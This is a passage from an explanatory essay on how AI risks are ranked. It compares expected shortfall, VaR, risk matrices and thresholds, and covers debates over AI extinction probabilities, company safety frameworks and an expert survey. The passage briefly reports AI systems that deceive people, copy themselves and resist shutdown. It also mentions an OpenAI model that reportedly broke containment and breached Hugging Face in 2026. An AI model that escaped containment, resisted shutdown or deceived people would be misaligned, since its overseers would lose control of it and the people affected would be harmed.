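| 1.5 | 32 | 3 |
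| 1.1 | 13 | 11 |
| 1 or below | 10 or less | No finite value |

At a tail index of 3, a bank could get almost all the information in ES by multiplying its VaR by 1.5. Near 1, the ratio of ES to VaR is very sensitive to the index, which is hard to estimate. The usual method, the Hill estimator, uses only the largest losses, often the top 1% to 5%. Its standard error is roughly the estimate divided by the square root of the number of losses used. If an assessor estimates an index of 1.2 from 100 such losses, which requires a record of at least 2,000, the best estimate of ES is six times VaR. But the 95% confidence interval for the index runs from about 0.96 to 1.44. ES is 3.3 times VaR at the upper end and infinite at the lower end.

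Indices this low are common outside the stock market. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from nuclear accidents and cyberattacks, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes. Deaths in pandemics also have an index below 1. For banks' operational losses, a study of eight business lines found indices from 0.7 to 1.2. Six were below 1, though only two clearly so. These results help explain why regulators gave up on modelling these losses. Harm from AI could well resemble harm from cyberattacks or pandemics more than daily stock market losses.

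### When the average is infinite

An index of 1 or below means that the average loss is infinite. The average of a growing record of such losses never settles, because occasionally a new loss is large enough to raise it again. ES at every confidence level and expected harm are also infinite, so neither can be used to rank two such risks, though VaR and likelihood still can.

Real losses are finite, since there is only so much money and so many people in the world. Chen and Wang accept this, but warn that capping the distribution can give varying or misleading results. For a Pareto loss with a minimum of $1 million and an index of 0.7, the average is about $103 million if the largest possible loss is $100 billion, and about $835 million if it is $100 trillion. Two assessors who agree about every recorded loss could therefore get averages that differ by a factor of eight, only because they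 assume different worst cases.

When the average loss is infinite, the usual advice to spread risks also reverses. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) explains that pooling independent losses of this type can make the pooled loss more likely to exceed any given threshold. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (2024) finds that the more diversified of two portfolios of such losses has larger tail probabilities. *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026) traces such results to work by Ibragimov in 2005.

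Suppose ten insurers each cover one nuclear plant, and the losses from accidents are independent and have an index of 0.7. If the insurers instead share the risk, each pays a tenth of the losses at all ten plants. Each insurer then faces ten possible accidents instead of one, but an accident has to be ten times as large to cost it the same amount. With an index of 0.7, a loss ten times as large is only about five times less likely, so sharing roughly doubles each insurer's chance of an extreme loss.

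This weakens one of mathematicians' objections to VaR, that it can rise when a bank spreads its risks. For losses like these, spreading really does raise the chance of exceeding a given amount. A cap on losses restores part of the case for spreading, because ES becomes finite and subadditive again and sharing lowers the chance of losses close to the cap. But the ten insurers are still more likely to exceed any threshold below a tenth of the cap if they share. A government deciding whether hospitals should depend on one AI model or ten would therefore need to know which losses it most wants to avoid, as well as whether the ten models would really fail independently.

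### The case against AI extinction probabilities

All of these methods start from a record of losses. For AI catastrophes there is no such record, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this makes the probabilities useless for government. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) is about human extinction. Its argument has these steps:

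1. A government should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who bases policy on a probability must be able to justify it.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability by past cases, by a reliable theory, or by personal judgment backed by a good track record.
3. No past cases are similar enough to extinction caused by AI.
4. No theory predicts it.
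5. A track record can't show who is good at estimating such rare events.

They conclude that governments should reject policies, notably restrictions on AI development, that are attractive only if the risk is high.

They consider the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but argue that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They contrast AI with asteroids, whose risk can be estimated using theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them work out how much dust would cause agriculture to collapse. Without past cases or a theory, AI forecasters rely on judgment. In a 2022 tournament, a high estimate from the AI experts was at least 100 times a low one from the "superforecasters", people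 with training and proven skill in forecasting.

Step 5 relies on a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G never reports a probability below 1%. G scores almost as well as F, because G is wrong only about the 1% of events whose true probability is below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts for us to be 95% sure that F would score better under the logarithmic scoring rule, and around a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared error. They call systematic overestimation of tail risks "simply empirically undetectable".

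This is too strong. The numbers are huge because F and G answer different questions, so luck on ordinary events outweighs the small difference between the two. If both answer the same questions, that luck cancels out, and by a rough calculation, about a thousand questions on events with a true probability below 1% are enough under either rule. Large exaggerations are even easier to catch. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million, almost certainly none of them will happen. If the forecasts were right, the chance of that would be only 5%.

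Still, none of those 300 questions would be about human extinction. Someone who is good at estimating rare bank failures or earthquakes may have no special insight into AI, so step 5 holds only in a weaker form and depends mostly on step 3.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule is another reason for suspicion, because anyone who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it happens. These reasons don't show how large the bias is.

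### Forecasting AI milestones

Narayanan and Kapoor do see value in forecasting AI milestones, such as benchmark results or economic effects, because these forecasts can build up a track record. But it is hard to find a milestone that is both clearly defined and important. More than 1,300 forecasters on the website Metaculus together gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with that figure, but only because the question defines intelligence by results on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They say such results don't even let us predict whether AI will replace workers.

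They think forecasts of direct effects, such as changes in the labor market or military spending on AI, could be more useful, although these effects are harder to define and measure.

A good record of forecasting AI milestones would still be little evidence of skill at forecasting extinction, since someone can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether people will keep control of it. Forecasting experts gave much lower estimates of extinction risk than AI experts did, and Narayanan and Kapoor write that if people give any weight to such estimates, it should be to the forecasters', because past research found that trained forecasters do better than specialists. But the forecasters' methods were proven in fields such as geopolitics, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that skill in one field need not carry over to a question as unusual as extinction by AI.

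### Regulating without a reliable number

The law professor Matthew Tokson replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), published on the website Lawfare. He first disputes step 1, arguing that reasonable people reject the beliefs behind many laws, so the principle would rule out much existing regulation. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate or guess at the risks. Where there is a nontrivial chance of catastrophe, he recommends "maximin", choosing the policy with the best worst case.

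He is right that governments have never needed precise figures to act. But maximin still requires a judgment of probability, because someone has to decide which catastrophes have a nontrivial chance of happening. A critic could also describe a catastrophe that follows from restricting AI, such as a pandemic that a better AI system would have stopped.

Tokson also disputes step 3. Extinction by AI is unprecedented, but its parts have precedents. AI already beats people in many narrow fields, existing systems have sometimes pursued goals their makers didn't intend, and invasive species have wiped out native ones. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each part and multiply them. This makes it easier to see where people disagree, but it doesn't make the answer precise. If three parts each have a probability between 10% and 90%, the product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 73%.

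Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restrictions would increase the risk, but a reader commented under the essay that nobody can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk.

### Scenarios for insurers

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is a problem even before anyone assigns probabilities, because nobody has yet imagined many of the things that could go wrong. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of. A forecaster who looks only at past events assumes that nothing worse can happen. UBS did much the same when it relied on five quiet years of AAA prices.

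They model their solution on terrorism insurance. The US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The request specifies the amount of explosive, the wind speed and the neighborhoods downwind. No such attack has happened, but insurers can estimate their losses because they know which buildings and workers they cover there.

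For AI, Carpenter and colleagues propose a repeated procedure:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, such as a poison attack on the New York subway by a terrorist who had an AI system's help.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimates how probable the event is and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for events that have actually happened.
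4. The agency combines the figures into a new estimate of the overall risk.
5. It publishes the story and the estimate.
6. It writes another story, and the process starts again.

The two groups stay independent so that the people who invent a disaster scenario don't also decide how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to restrain exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because an alarming idea has to be spelled out as a specific chain of events that someone else judges.

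The terrorism precedent supports only half of this, because the Atlanta request asked insurers for the size of the loss, which they are well placed to estimate, but not for its probability. An underwriter estimating the probability of the subway attack has no more past cases to draw on than anyone else. Detailed scenarios add a further difficulty, because each added detail can only lower a scenario's probability. One scenario may therefore be very unlikely even if some attack of the same general kind isn't, and the agency would need a great many scenarios to cover that kind.

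The mathematical model behind the proposal also assumes that the average loss from a catastrophe is finite. If AI catastrophes resemble cyberattacks or pandemics, with a tail index below 1, the average is finite only because the world limits how much can be lost. The average will then depend heavily on the largest loss in any scenario that someone has written.

### Whether likelihood escapes the objection

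Ranking risks by likelihood requires the probabilities that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. If nobody knows whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1% or one in a million, nobody can reliably rank it by likelihood. Probabilities are elicitable, while expected shortfall on its own is not, but that advantage doesn't help when there are no outcomes to score the estimates against.

Ranking risks by likelihood is nevertheless more stable than ranking them by expected harm. A catastrophe stays near the bottom of a likelihood ranking whether its probability is estimated at 1% or one in a million, but that difference could move it from first place to last in a ranking by expected harm.

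But a ranking doesn't require an exact probability. Take risk A, with a 30% chance of a $10 million loss, and risk B, with an estimated 0.5% chance of a $100 billion loss. B ranks first by expected harm as long as its probability is above 0.003%, and by 99% ES as long as it is above 0.0001%. If B's probability is 100 times lower than estimated, B still ranks first on both measures. If it is 1,000 times lower, B falls behind A on expected harm but not on ES. An unreliable estimate affects the order only when the plausible range includes the probability at which A and B tie, and an assessor can calculate that probability before debating how likely B is.

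A skeptic may object that a break-even point of one in a million lets almost any imaginable disaster top the list. This is a drawback of 99% ES, which multiplies small probabilities by a hundred.

When every risk on a list is a possible catastrophe, ranking them by likelihood depends entirely on disputed probabilities. The severities may be better known than the probabilities. An assessor may have no idea whether an AI system is more likely to black out a town or a whole country, but still know how many people live in each.

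## How AI risks are ranked today

No major standard, law or company policy on AI requires ranking risks by likelihood alone, and all of them consider severity somewhere. Premise 3, that ranking AI risks by likelihood has the same defect as value-at-risk (VaR), therefore describes a practice that nobody officially recommends. But assessments can still ignore severity in less obvious ways. An assessor may have to judge a risk plausible or foreseeable before considering how bad it would be, and some rules treat all harms above a certain size as equal.

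### Standards and laws

ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", whether good or bad. For AI safety, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) prioritizes a narrower standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people.

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also combines likelihood with consequences. Organizations prioritize risks by impact, likelihood and available resources. If a system presents catastrophic risks, they should stop developing it until they can manage those risks. NIST suggests estimating likelihood from past uses of similar systems and public incident reports, among other data. Such data are most useful for harms that have already happened.

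The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Companies that sell "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, must identify and evaluate the known and reasonably foreseeable risks. The Act bans some other uses outright. *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, gives the example of AI that infers people's emotions at work or school, which the Act prohibits regardless of its costs and benefits.

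Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an example policy based mainly on the Code. Under this policy, a company identifies risks, analyzes their probability and severity, and then decides whether they are acceptable. The Code also requires every signatory to assess four risks, even if they seem improbable: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model.

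California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, sets a minimum severity for "catastrophic risk". It defines the term as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition treats an incident that kills 51 people the same as one that kills 50 million. It also leaves out repeated smaller harms, such as 100 separate accidents that each kill 40 people.

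### What the AI companies do

Large AI companies mostly don't publish a ranking of risks. They select a few severe ones and test whether a model is capable enough to cause them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It covers only "severe harm", which means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by helping an expert design a pathogen that could kill millions. Severity therefore determines which risks the framework covers and, roughly, which threshold a capability meets.

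OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach in a second document, which it published in May to meet its legal duties. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework. But the framework was still in use on September 1, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

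The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, uses a much lower threshold for severe harm, close to the one in SB 53. An accident that killed 200 people would count as severe under this document but not under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for three of the four risks in the EU Code, and is still developing a method for the fourth, harmful manipulation.

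Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and sets no general numerical floor for it. For new chemical and biological weapons, its benchmark is an event with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks that remain after its safeguards and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify those risks.

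The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework starts with the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm. For each one, the company works out the minimum capabilities a model would need, and it adds safeguards when a model approaches that level.

Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability thresholds use what a model can do as a stand-in for risk and mainly capture whether a harm is possible. This is almost the opposite of ranking by likelihood. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon gets stronger safeguards even if nobody can estimate how many people would try. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had. But capability thresholds don't show which danger is worse, so a company with one model over its biological threshold and another over its cybersecurity threshold still has to decide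 which problem deserves more money.

### Losing a risk before weighing it

The table lists how each document treats severity and what an assessor has to decide before weighing it.

| Document | How severity counts | Earlier test |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 and the NIST framework | Considered together with likelihood | No explicit test of likelihood |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Combined with probability | Is a misuse "reasonably foreseeable"? |
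| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Combined with probability | Is the risk known or "reasonably foreseeable"? |
| EU Code of Practice | Estimated with probability, then sorted into tiers | Is the risk systemic? Four always count |
| SB 53 | Floor of 50 casualties or $1 billion | Is the risk "foreseeable and material"? |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Floor of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars, then tiers | Is it "plausible" and "measurable", among other criteria? |
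| Anthropic's policy | Floor described in words | For sabotage by AI, is it "plausible" that the system could do it? |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Floor of "severe harm", then capability levels | Is the route to harm "foreseeable"? |

None of these tests sets a probability threshold, so an assessor has to choose one, perhaps without noticing. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of causing an accident that kills 60 people and a 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million. Both death tolls exceed SB 53's floor. The expected harm is 12 deaths from the accident and 10,000 from the pandemic. But an assessor who takes "material" to mean a chance of at least 1% would exclude the pandemic before calculating its expected harm.

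Lawyers could read "material" differently. SB 53 doesn't define the word, but in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about what companies must tell investors, the US Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. If a court applied the same test to SB 53, the pandemic would stay on the list.

"Foreseeable" refers to what people can anticipate. Guide 51 ties foreseeable misuse to readily predictable human behavior, which fits a customer who ignores the instructions better than a terrorist with an unusual plan. In OpenAI's framework, "plausible" requires that someone can identify a causal chain leading to the harm. A chain with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring would pass this test, but the test excludes dangers that nobody can yet explain, even if they are quite likely.

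In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks from its tracked list to a list for further research, which shows how a severe risk can lose priority. The company said that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information, and that anyone trying to build a weapon faces large physical barriers, such as obtaining fissile material. These reasons concern measurement and likelihood, and neither makes a nuclear explosion less severe. OpenAI continued its research and its safeguards against requests for help with weapons, but it no longer had a capability threshold for nuclear risks. It also put AI systems that copy themselves and resist shutdown on the research list, because it considered its account of how they might cause harm too immature.

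OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets all five of its criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that this limits the framework to specific, named and measurable dangers.

OpenAI excluded mass persuasion for a different reason. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria, which cover only harms that meet its definition of severe, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. A year later, the company brought harmful manipulation back in its second document, which implements the EU Code. According to GovAI's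 *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53 and the EU AI Act, so a company's choice of which risks to track can in turn affect the law.

Companies can also miss a growing risk by measuring only how much each model adds to it. Suppose a company accepts any model that raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by no more than 0.1 percentage points compared with the best model already available. After 20 such models, from this company and its competitors, the chance could be two percentage points higher, even though each one met the limit. Ziosi and colleagues warn about this kind of shifting baseline. Anthropic partly addresses the problem in its policy by promising to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models pose similar risks.

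### Risk matrices

An assessor who considers both likelihood and severity can still lose most of the information about severity when combining them. Assessors often combine them in a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood on one axis and bands of severity on the other. The EU Code allows this as one way to state a risk estimate.

Suppose an assessor numbers the bands from 1 to 3 and multiplies them:

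| | Minor: below $5 million (1) | Serious: $5 million to $1 billion (2) | Severe: above $1 billion (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely: above 20% (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Possible: 1% to 20% (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Unlikely: below 1% (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Risk A, the 30% chance of a $10 million loss, scores 6. Risk B, the 0.5% chance of a $100 billion loss, scores 3, although its expected harm is more than 160 times as large. If B's loss were $100 trillion, it would still score 3, because the top severity band covers every loss above $1 billion. So although the matrix includes severity, it has the same flaw as VaR, which ignores how large losses are beyond its threshold.

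The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that better colors or scores cannot fully solve the problem. He required only that every risk in a matrix's highest category have a larger expected harm than every risk in its lowest. The cell for the least likely and most severe risks covers probabilities down to zero, so some of its risks have less expected harm than some risks in the lowest category. A matrix that meets Cox's requirement therefore cannot give top priority to any risk in the least likely band, however severe it is. Adding a band for even smaller probabilities only moves the problem to the new band.

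Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, possibly fewer than one in ten. When severe risks tend to be rare and mild ones common, a matrix can do worse than a coin toss. Take a two-by-two matrix in which likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1 and are split at 0.5. It rates a risk "low" if both are below 0.5 and "medium" if one is above. Suppose likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75. A risk with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 rates low, with an expected harm (likelihood times severity) of 0.14. A risk with likelihood 0.1 and severity 0.65 rates medium, with an expected harm of 0.065. Every medium risk in this example has a smaller expected harm than every low one. AI risks may well follow a similar pattern, since biased decisions are common and catastrophes are rare. Here the matrix wrongly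 ranks the rare, severe risk above one of middling likelihood and severity, so matrices don't always neglect catastrophes.

An assessor can avoid the worst errors by making each band ten times as large as the one before and adding the band numbers instead of multiplying them. If two scores differ by at least two, the higher-scoring risk always has the larger expected harm. This works only if the severity bands continue up to the largest possible harm.

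### Starting from an acceptable level of risk

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares two ways they could define these thresholds, by capability or by risk. A risk threshold limits the likelihood of a harm of a given severity. For instance, a company might limit how many percentage points its model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage.

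Other industries already set limits on risk by probability. Under American aviation rules, a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per hour of flight. For British nuclear plants, the risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Koessler and colleagues argue that a company that sets its risk threshold in advance can't call a risk acceptable just because it wants to release the model, and can spend its safety budget consistently across dangers. But estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and a strict threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether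 to release a model.

As a simplified example, suppose a company decides that its model may add at most one in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Its analysts estimate that ten groups a year will attempt such an attack. The model can then add at most about one in 10,000 to each group's chance of success. The analysts work out which kinds of laboratory help would exceed that limit, and those become the capability threshold. If they expected 100 groups instead of ten, the limit for each group would be ten times stricter. A capability threshold set without this calculation may not account for the number of attackers, which doesn't depend on what the model can do.

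A single risk threshold has the same defect as VaR because it treats an attack that kills 2,000 people the same as one that kills 2 billion. A company can reduce this problem by setting several limits, with lower probabilities for larger harms. Dutch guidelines for hazardous industrial plants, for example, limit the yearly probability of an accident that kills at least ten people to one in 100,000, and of one that kills at least 100 to one in 10 million.

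### Documented harms and larger ones

The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that institutions have spent significant resources on well-documented harms from AI, such as biased algorithms, and far less on larger dangers to critical infrastructure and democratic institutions. One reason, he says, is that people, including lawmakers, tend to overlook rare events with large consequences. Another is that conventional risk analysis encourages policymakers to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. He adds that AI companies don't pay for most of the damage they might do to society. Kolt recommends that regulators give more weight to the worst cases when they compare costs and benefits.

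His evidence that documented harms crowd out larger ones is limited. He reports that only around 2% of papers at the leading AI conference relate to safety, but this figure compares safety with all other research, not one kind of harm with another. The rules have also changed since he criticized the proposed EU AI Act. The final Act covers systemic risks from general-purpose models, and SB 53 and the company frameworks deal almost entirely with severe harms. Companies handle smaller, more common harms elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, leaves them to its usage policy and its research on social impacts.

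Other researchers think likely harms should come first. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues answered an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They wrote that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected harms that AI companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power.

One reason to agree with them is that there is better evidence about documented harms. An assessor can count the people whom a biased lending algorithm turned down and check whether a correction helped, whereas the probability of an AI catastrophe is disputed. But documented harms are a poor guide to new kinds of harm, as UBS found after relying on five calm years of prices for AAA-rated securities.

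Another reason to prioritize present harms is that they already have victims. Kolt himself mentions racial bias in tools that predict whether offenders will commit another crime, and medical chatbots that promoted self-harm. Someone may feel a stronger duty to people being harmed now than to people who might be harmed later. This moral reason doesn't depend on which risk has the larger expected harm.

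Likely harms may also be easier to reduce. Halving the probability of risk A, from 30% to 15%, would lower its expected harm by $1.5 million. Lowering the probability of risk B from 0.5% to 0.4985% would achieve as much. So work on A would reduce more expected harm only if people have almost no idea how to make B less likely, or if B is much less probable than they think. If B's true probability were one in a million, even eliminating it would lower expected harm by only $100,000.

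The burden of false alarms is a stronger argument, because false alarms are more common when the danger is rare. AEI's post includes low cost, few false alarms and few missed dangers among its conditions for managing a harm. Suppose regulators test 1,000 models with a test that catches 95% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If 300 models could cause a common harm, the test correctly flags 285 and wrongly flags 35. If only one model could cause a catastrophe, the test wrongly flags about 50 and may miss the dangerous one.

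Whether this is too many false alarms depends on severity. If the dangerous model would certainly cause $100 billion in damage, testing is worthwhile as long as each false alarm costs less than about $1.9 billion. If the model has only a 0.5% chance of causing that damage, the limit falls to about $9.5 million, and delaying the release of a popular model could easily cost more than that.

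## One set of AI risks ranked by several measures

Risks A and B are easy to compare because each has a single probability and a single loss, but a real AI risk can cause anything from slight to enormous harm. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Alexander Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts how probable five levels of harm were for each of 24 AI risks. Their answers let us rank the risks by several measures and see which ones change position.

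### What the experts estimated

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The experts came from 37 countries and needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications to take part. The three rounds of questions ran between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

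Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so 163 of them rated AI's lack of transparency but only 34 rated environmental harm. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among the five levels of harm, assuming that nobody would add new safeguards against AI risks before September 2030. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, defines the levels for ten kinds of harm, including these two:

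| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Below $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion |

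The other eight kinds of harm include damage to democracy and loss of privacy. If a risk could cause several kinds, experts used the highest level among them.

The study's main table lists the five risks with the highest mean severity, which is the average level from 1 to 5, weighted by the points:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
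| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means AI systems that can, for example, deceive people, develop weapons or copy themselves. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads companies or countries to release unsafe systems. "False information" covers only falsehoods that AI spreads inadvertently, and deliberate propaganda is a separate risk on the list.

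The intervals show roughly how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts. By a rough calculation, the 8.7-percentage-point gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is about 2.6 standard errors, too large to be easily explained by chance. The half-point gap between dangerous capabilities and weapons is too small to rank one above the other.

The intervals don't show whether the experts are right. Saeri and colleagues chose people for their knowledge of AI risks rather than a record of accurate forecasts, and worried experts may have been more likely to take part. The averages also hide sharp disagreement about catastrophes. The average would be 21.5% if everyone answered about that, but also if a quarter of the experts said 80% and the rest said 2%. The answers date from late 2025, before an OpenAI model broke containment and breached the AI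 platform Hugging Face in July 2026, an incident that Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) links to the debate about what could go wrong.

### Where the order changes

The study selected its top five risks by mean severity, although Axios reported that they stood out for their higher probabilities of catastrophe. False information is one of the five, but its 12.8% probability of catastrophe would not put it in the top five by that measure. Three risks outside the five have higher probabilities. Misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human ones, has a probability of about 17%, and PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* gives 17% for environmental harm and 14% for governance failure. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Severity Rankings*, on the project's own website, sorts risks by the share of points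 on "catastrophic" unless the reader switches to mean severity.

The two orders differ because mean severity gives little extra weight to a catastrophe. Each level brings financial losses at least about a hundred times as large as the level below, but its score is only one higher. Mean severity is therefore closer to an average of the number of zeros in the loss than to an average of the loss itself. Suppose the typical losses for levels 2 to 5 are $100,000, $10 million, $1 billion and $1 trillion. Moving ten of an expert's points up one level raises mean severity by 0.1, whichever level they start from. The expected loss rises by about $1 million if the points move from "minor" to "substantial", and by about $100 billion if they move from "severe" to "catastrophic".

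Another measure is each risk's probability of "substantial" or worse harm, which MIT FutureTech's chart *Severity × Likelihood* shows beside the risk's mean severity. This probability is the closest the project comes to a pure ranking by likelihood. Its threshold is very low, since "substantial" harm begins at a single casualty or a $1 million loss.

The two figures in the main table don't determine this probability, but they limit it. Let p₁ to p₅ be the probabilities of the five levels. For each risk:

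p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ = 1 − p₅

p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ = mean severity − 5p₅

For dangerous capabilities, the right-hand sides are 0.785 and 2.415. If the experts gave no points to the two lowest levels, the solution is 72.5% for "substantial" and 6% for "severe", and harm of at least the "substantial" level is certain. If they gave some points to "minor", they must have given more to "severe" to keep the same mean. At the other extreme, "minor" gets 36%, "substantial" gets nothing and "severe" gets 42%, so the chance of "substantial" or worse harm is 64%. For false information, that chance ranges from 66% to 100%, so either risk could rank first on this measure.

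At the 90% confidence level, value-at-risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (ES) are the same for both risks on the five-point scale. Each risk has more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, so the 90th percentile is level 5, and so is every outcome in the worst 10%. The same is true of all 18 risks with a chance of catastrophe above 10%, which make up three-quarters of the list.

Lowering the confidence level to 75% makes ES more useful for comparing the study's top five risks, while VaR is 4 for all of them. The 75% ES is 4.86 for dangerous capabilities and 4.51 for false information. But these values provide no information beyond the probability of catastrophe (level 5). For each of the five risks, the worst quarter of outcomes contains only levels 4 and 5, so ES equals 4 plus four times the probability of catastrophe.

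Calculating an expected loss requires a dollar value for each level of severity. If a catastrophe costs $1 trillion and a severe event $1 billion, dangerous capabilities have an expected loss of about $215 billion, 1.7 times the $128 billion for false information. The probability of a severe event is unknown, but whatever it is, it adds less than $1 billion to either figure.

| Measure | Dangerous capabilities | False information |
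|---|---|---|
| Chance of "substantial" or worse harm | 64% to 100% | 66% to 100% |
| Mean severity | 3.49 | 3.44 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| 90% VaR and 90% ES, five-point scale | 5 | 5 |
| 75% ES, five-point scale | 4.86 | 4.51 |
| Expected loss, $1 trillion per catastrophe | $215 billion | $128 billion |
| 90% ES, $1 trillion per catastrophe | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |

ES gives a tie in the last row even though it is now in dollars, because every catastrophe costs the same by assumption.

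The order also depends on what governments and companies do. In a second set of answers, the experts assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. Competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7%, while environmental harm fell only to 12%, which tied it for first with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. Only 34 people rated environmental harm, so its ranking is less certain than theirs.

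### A top level with no ceiling

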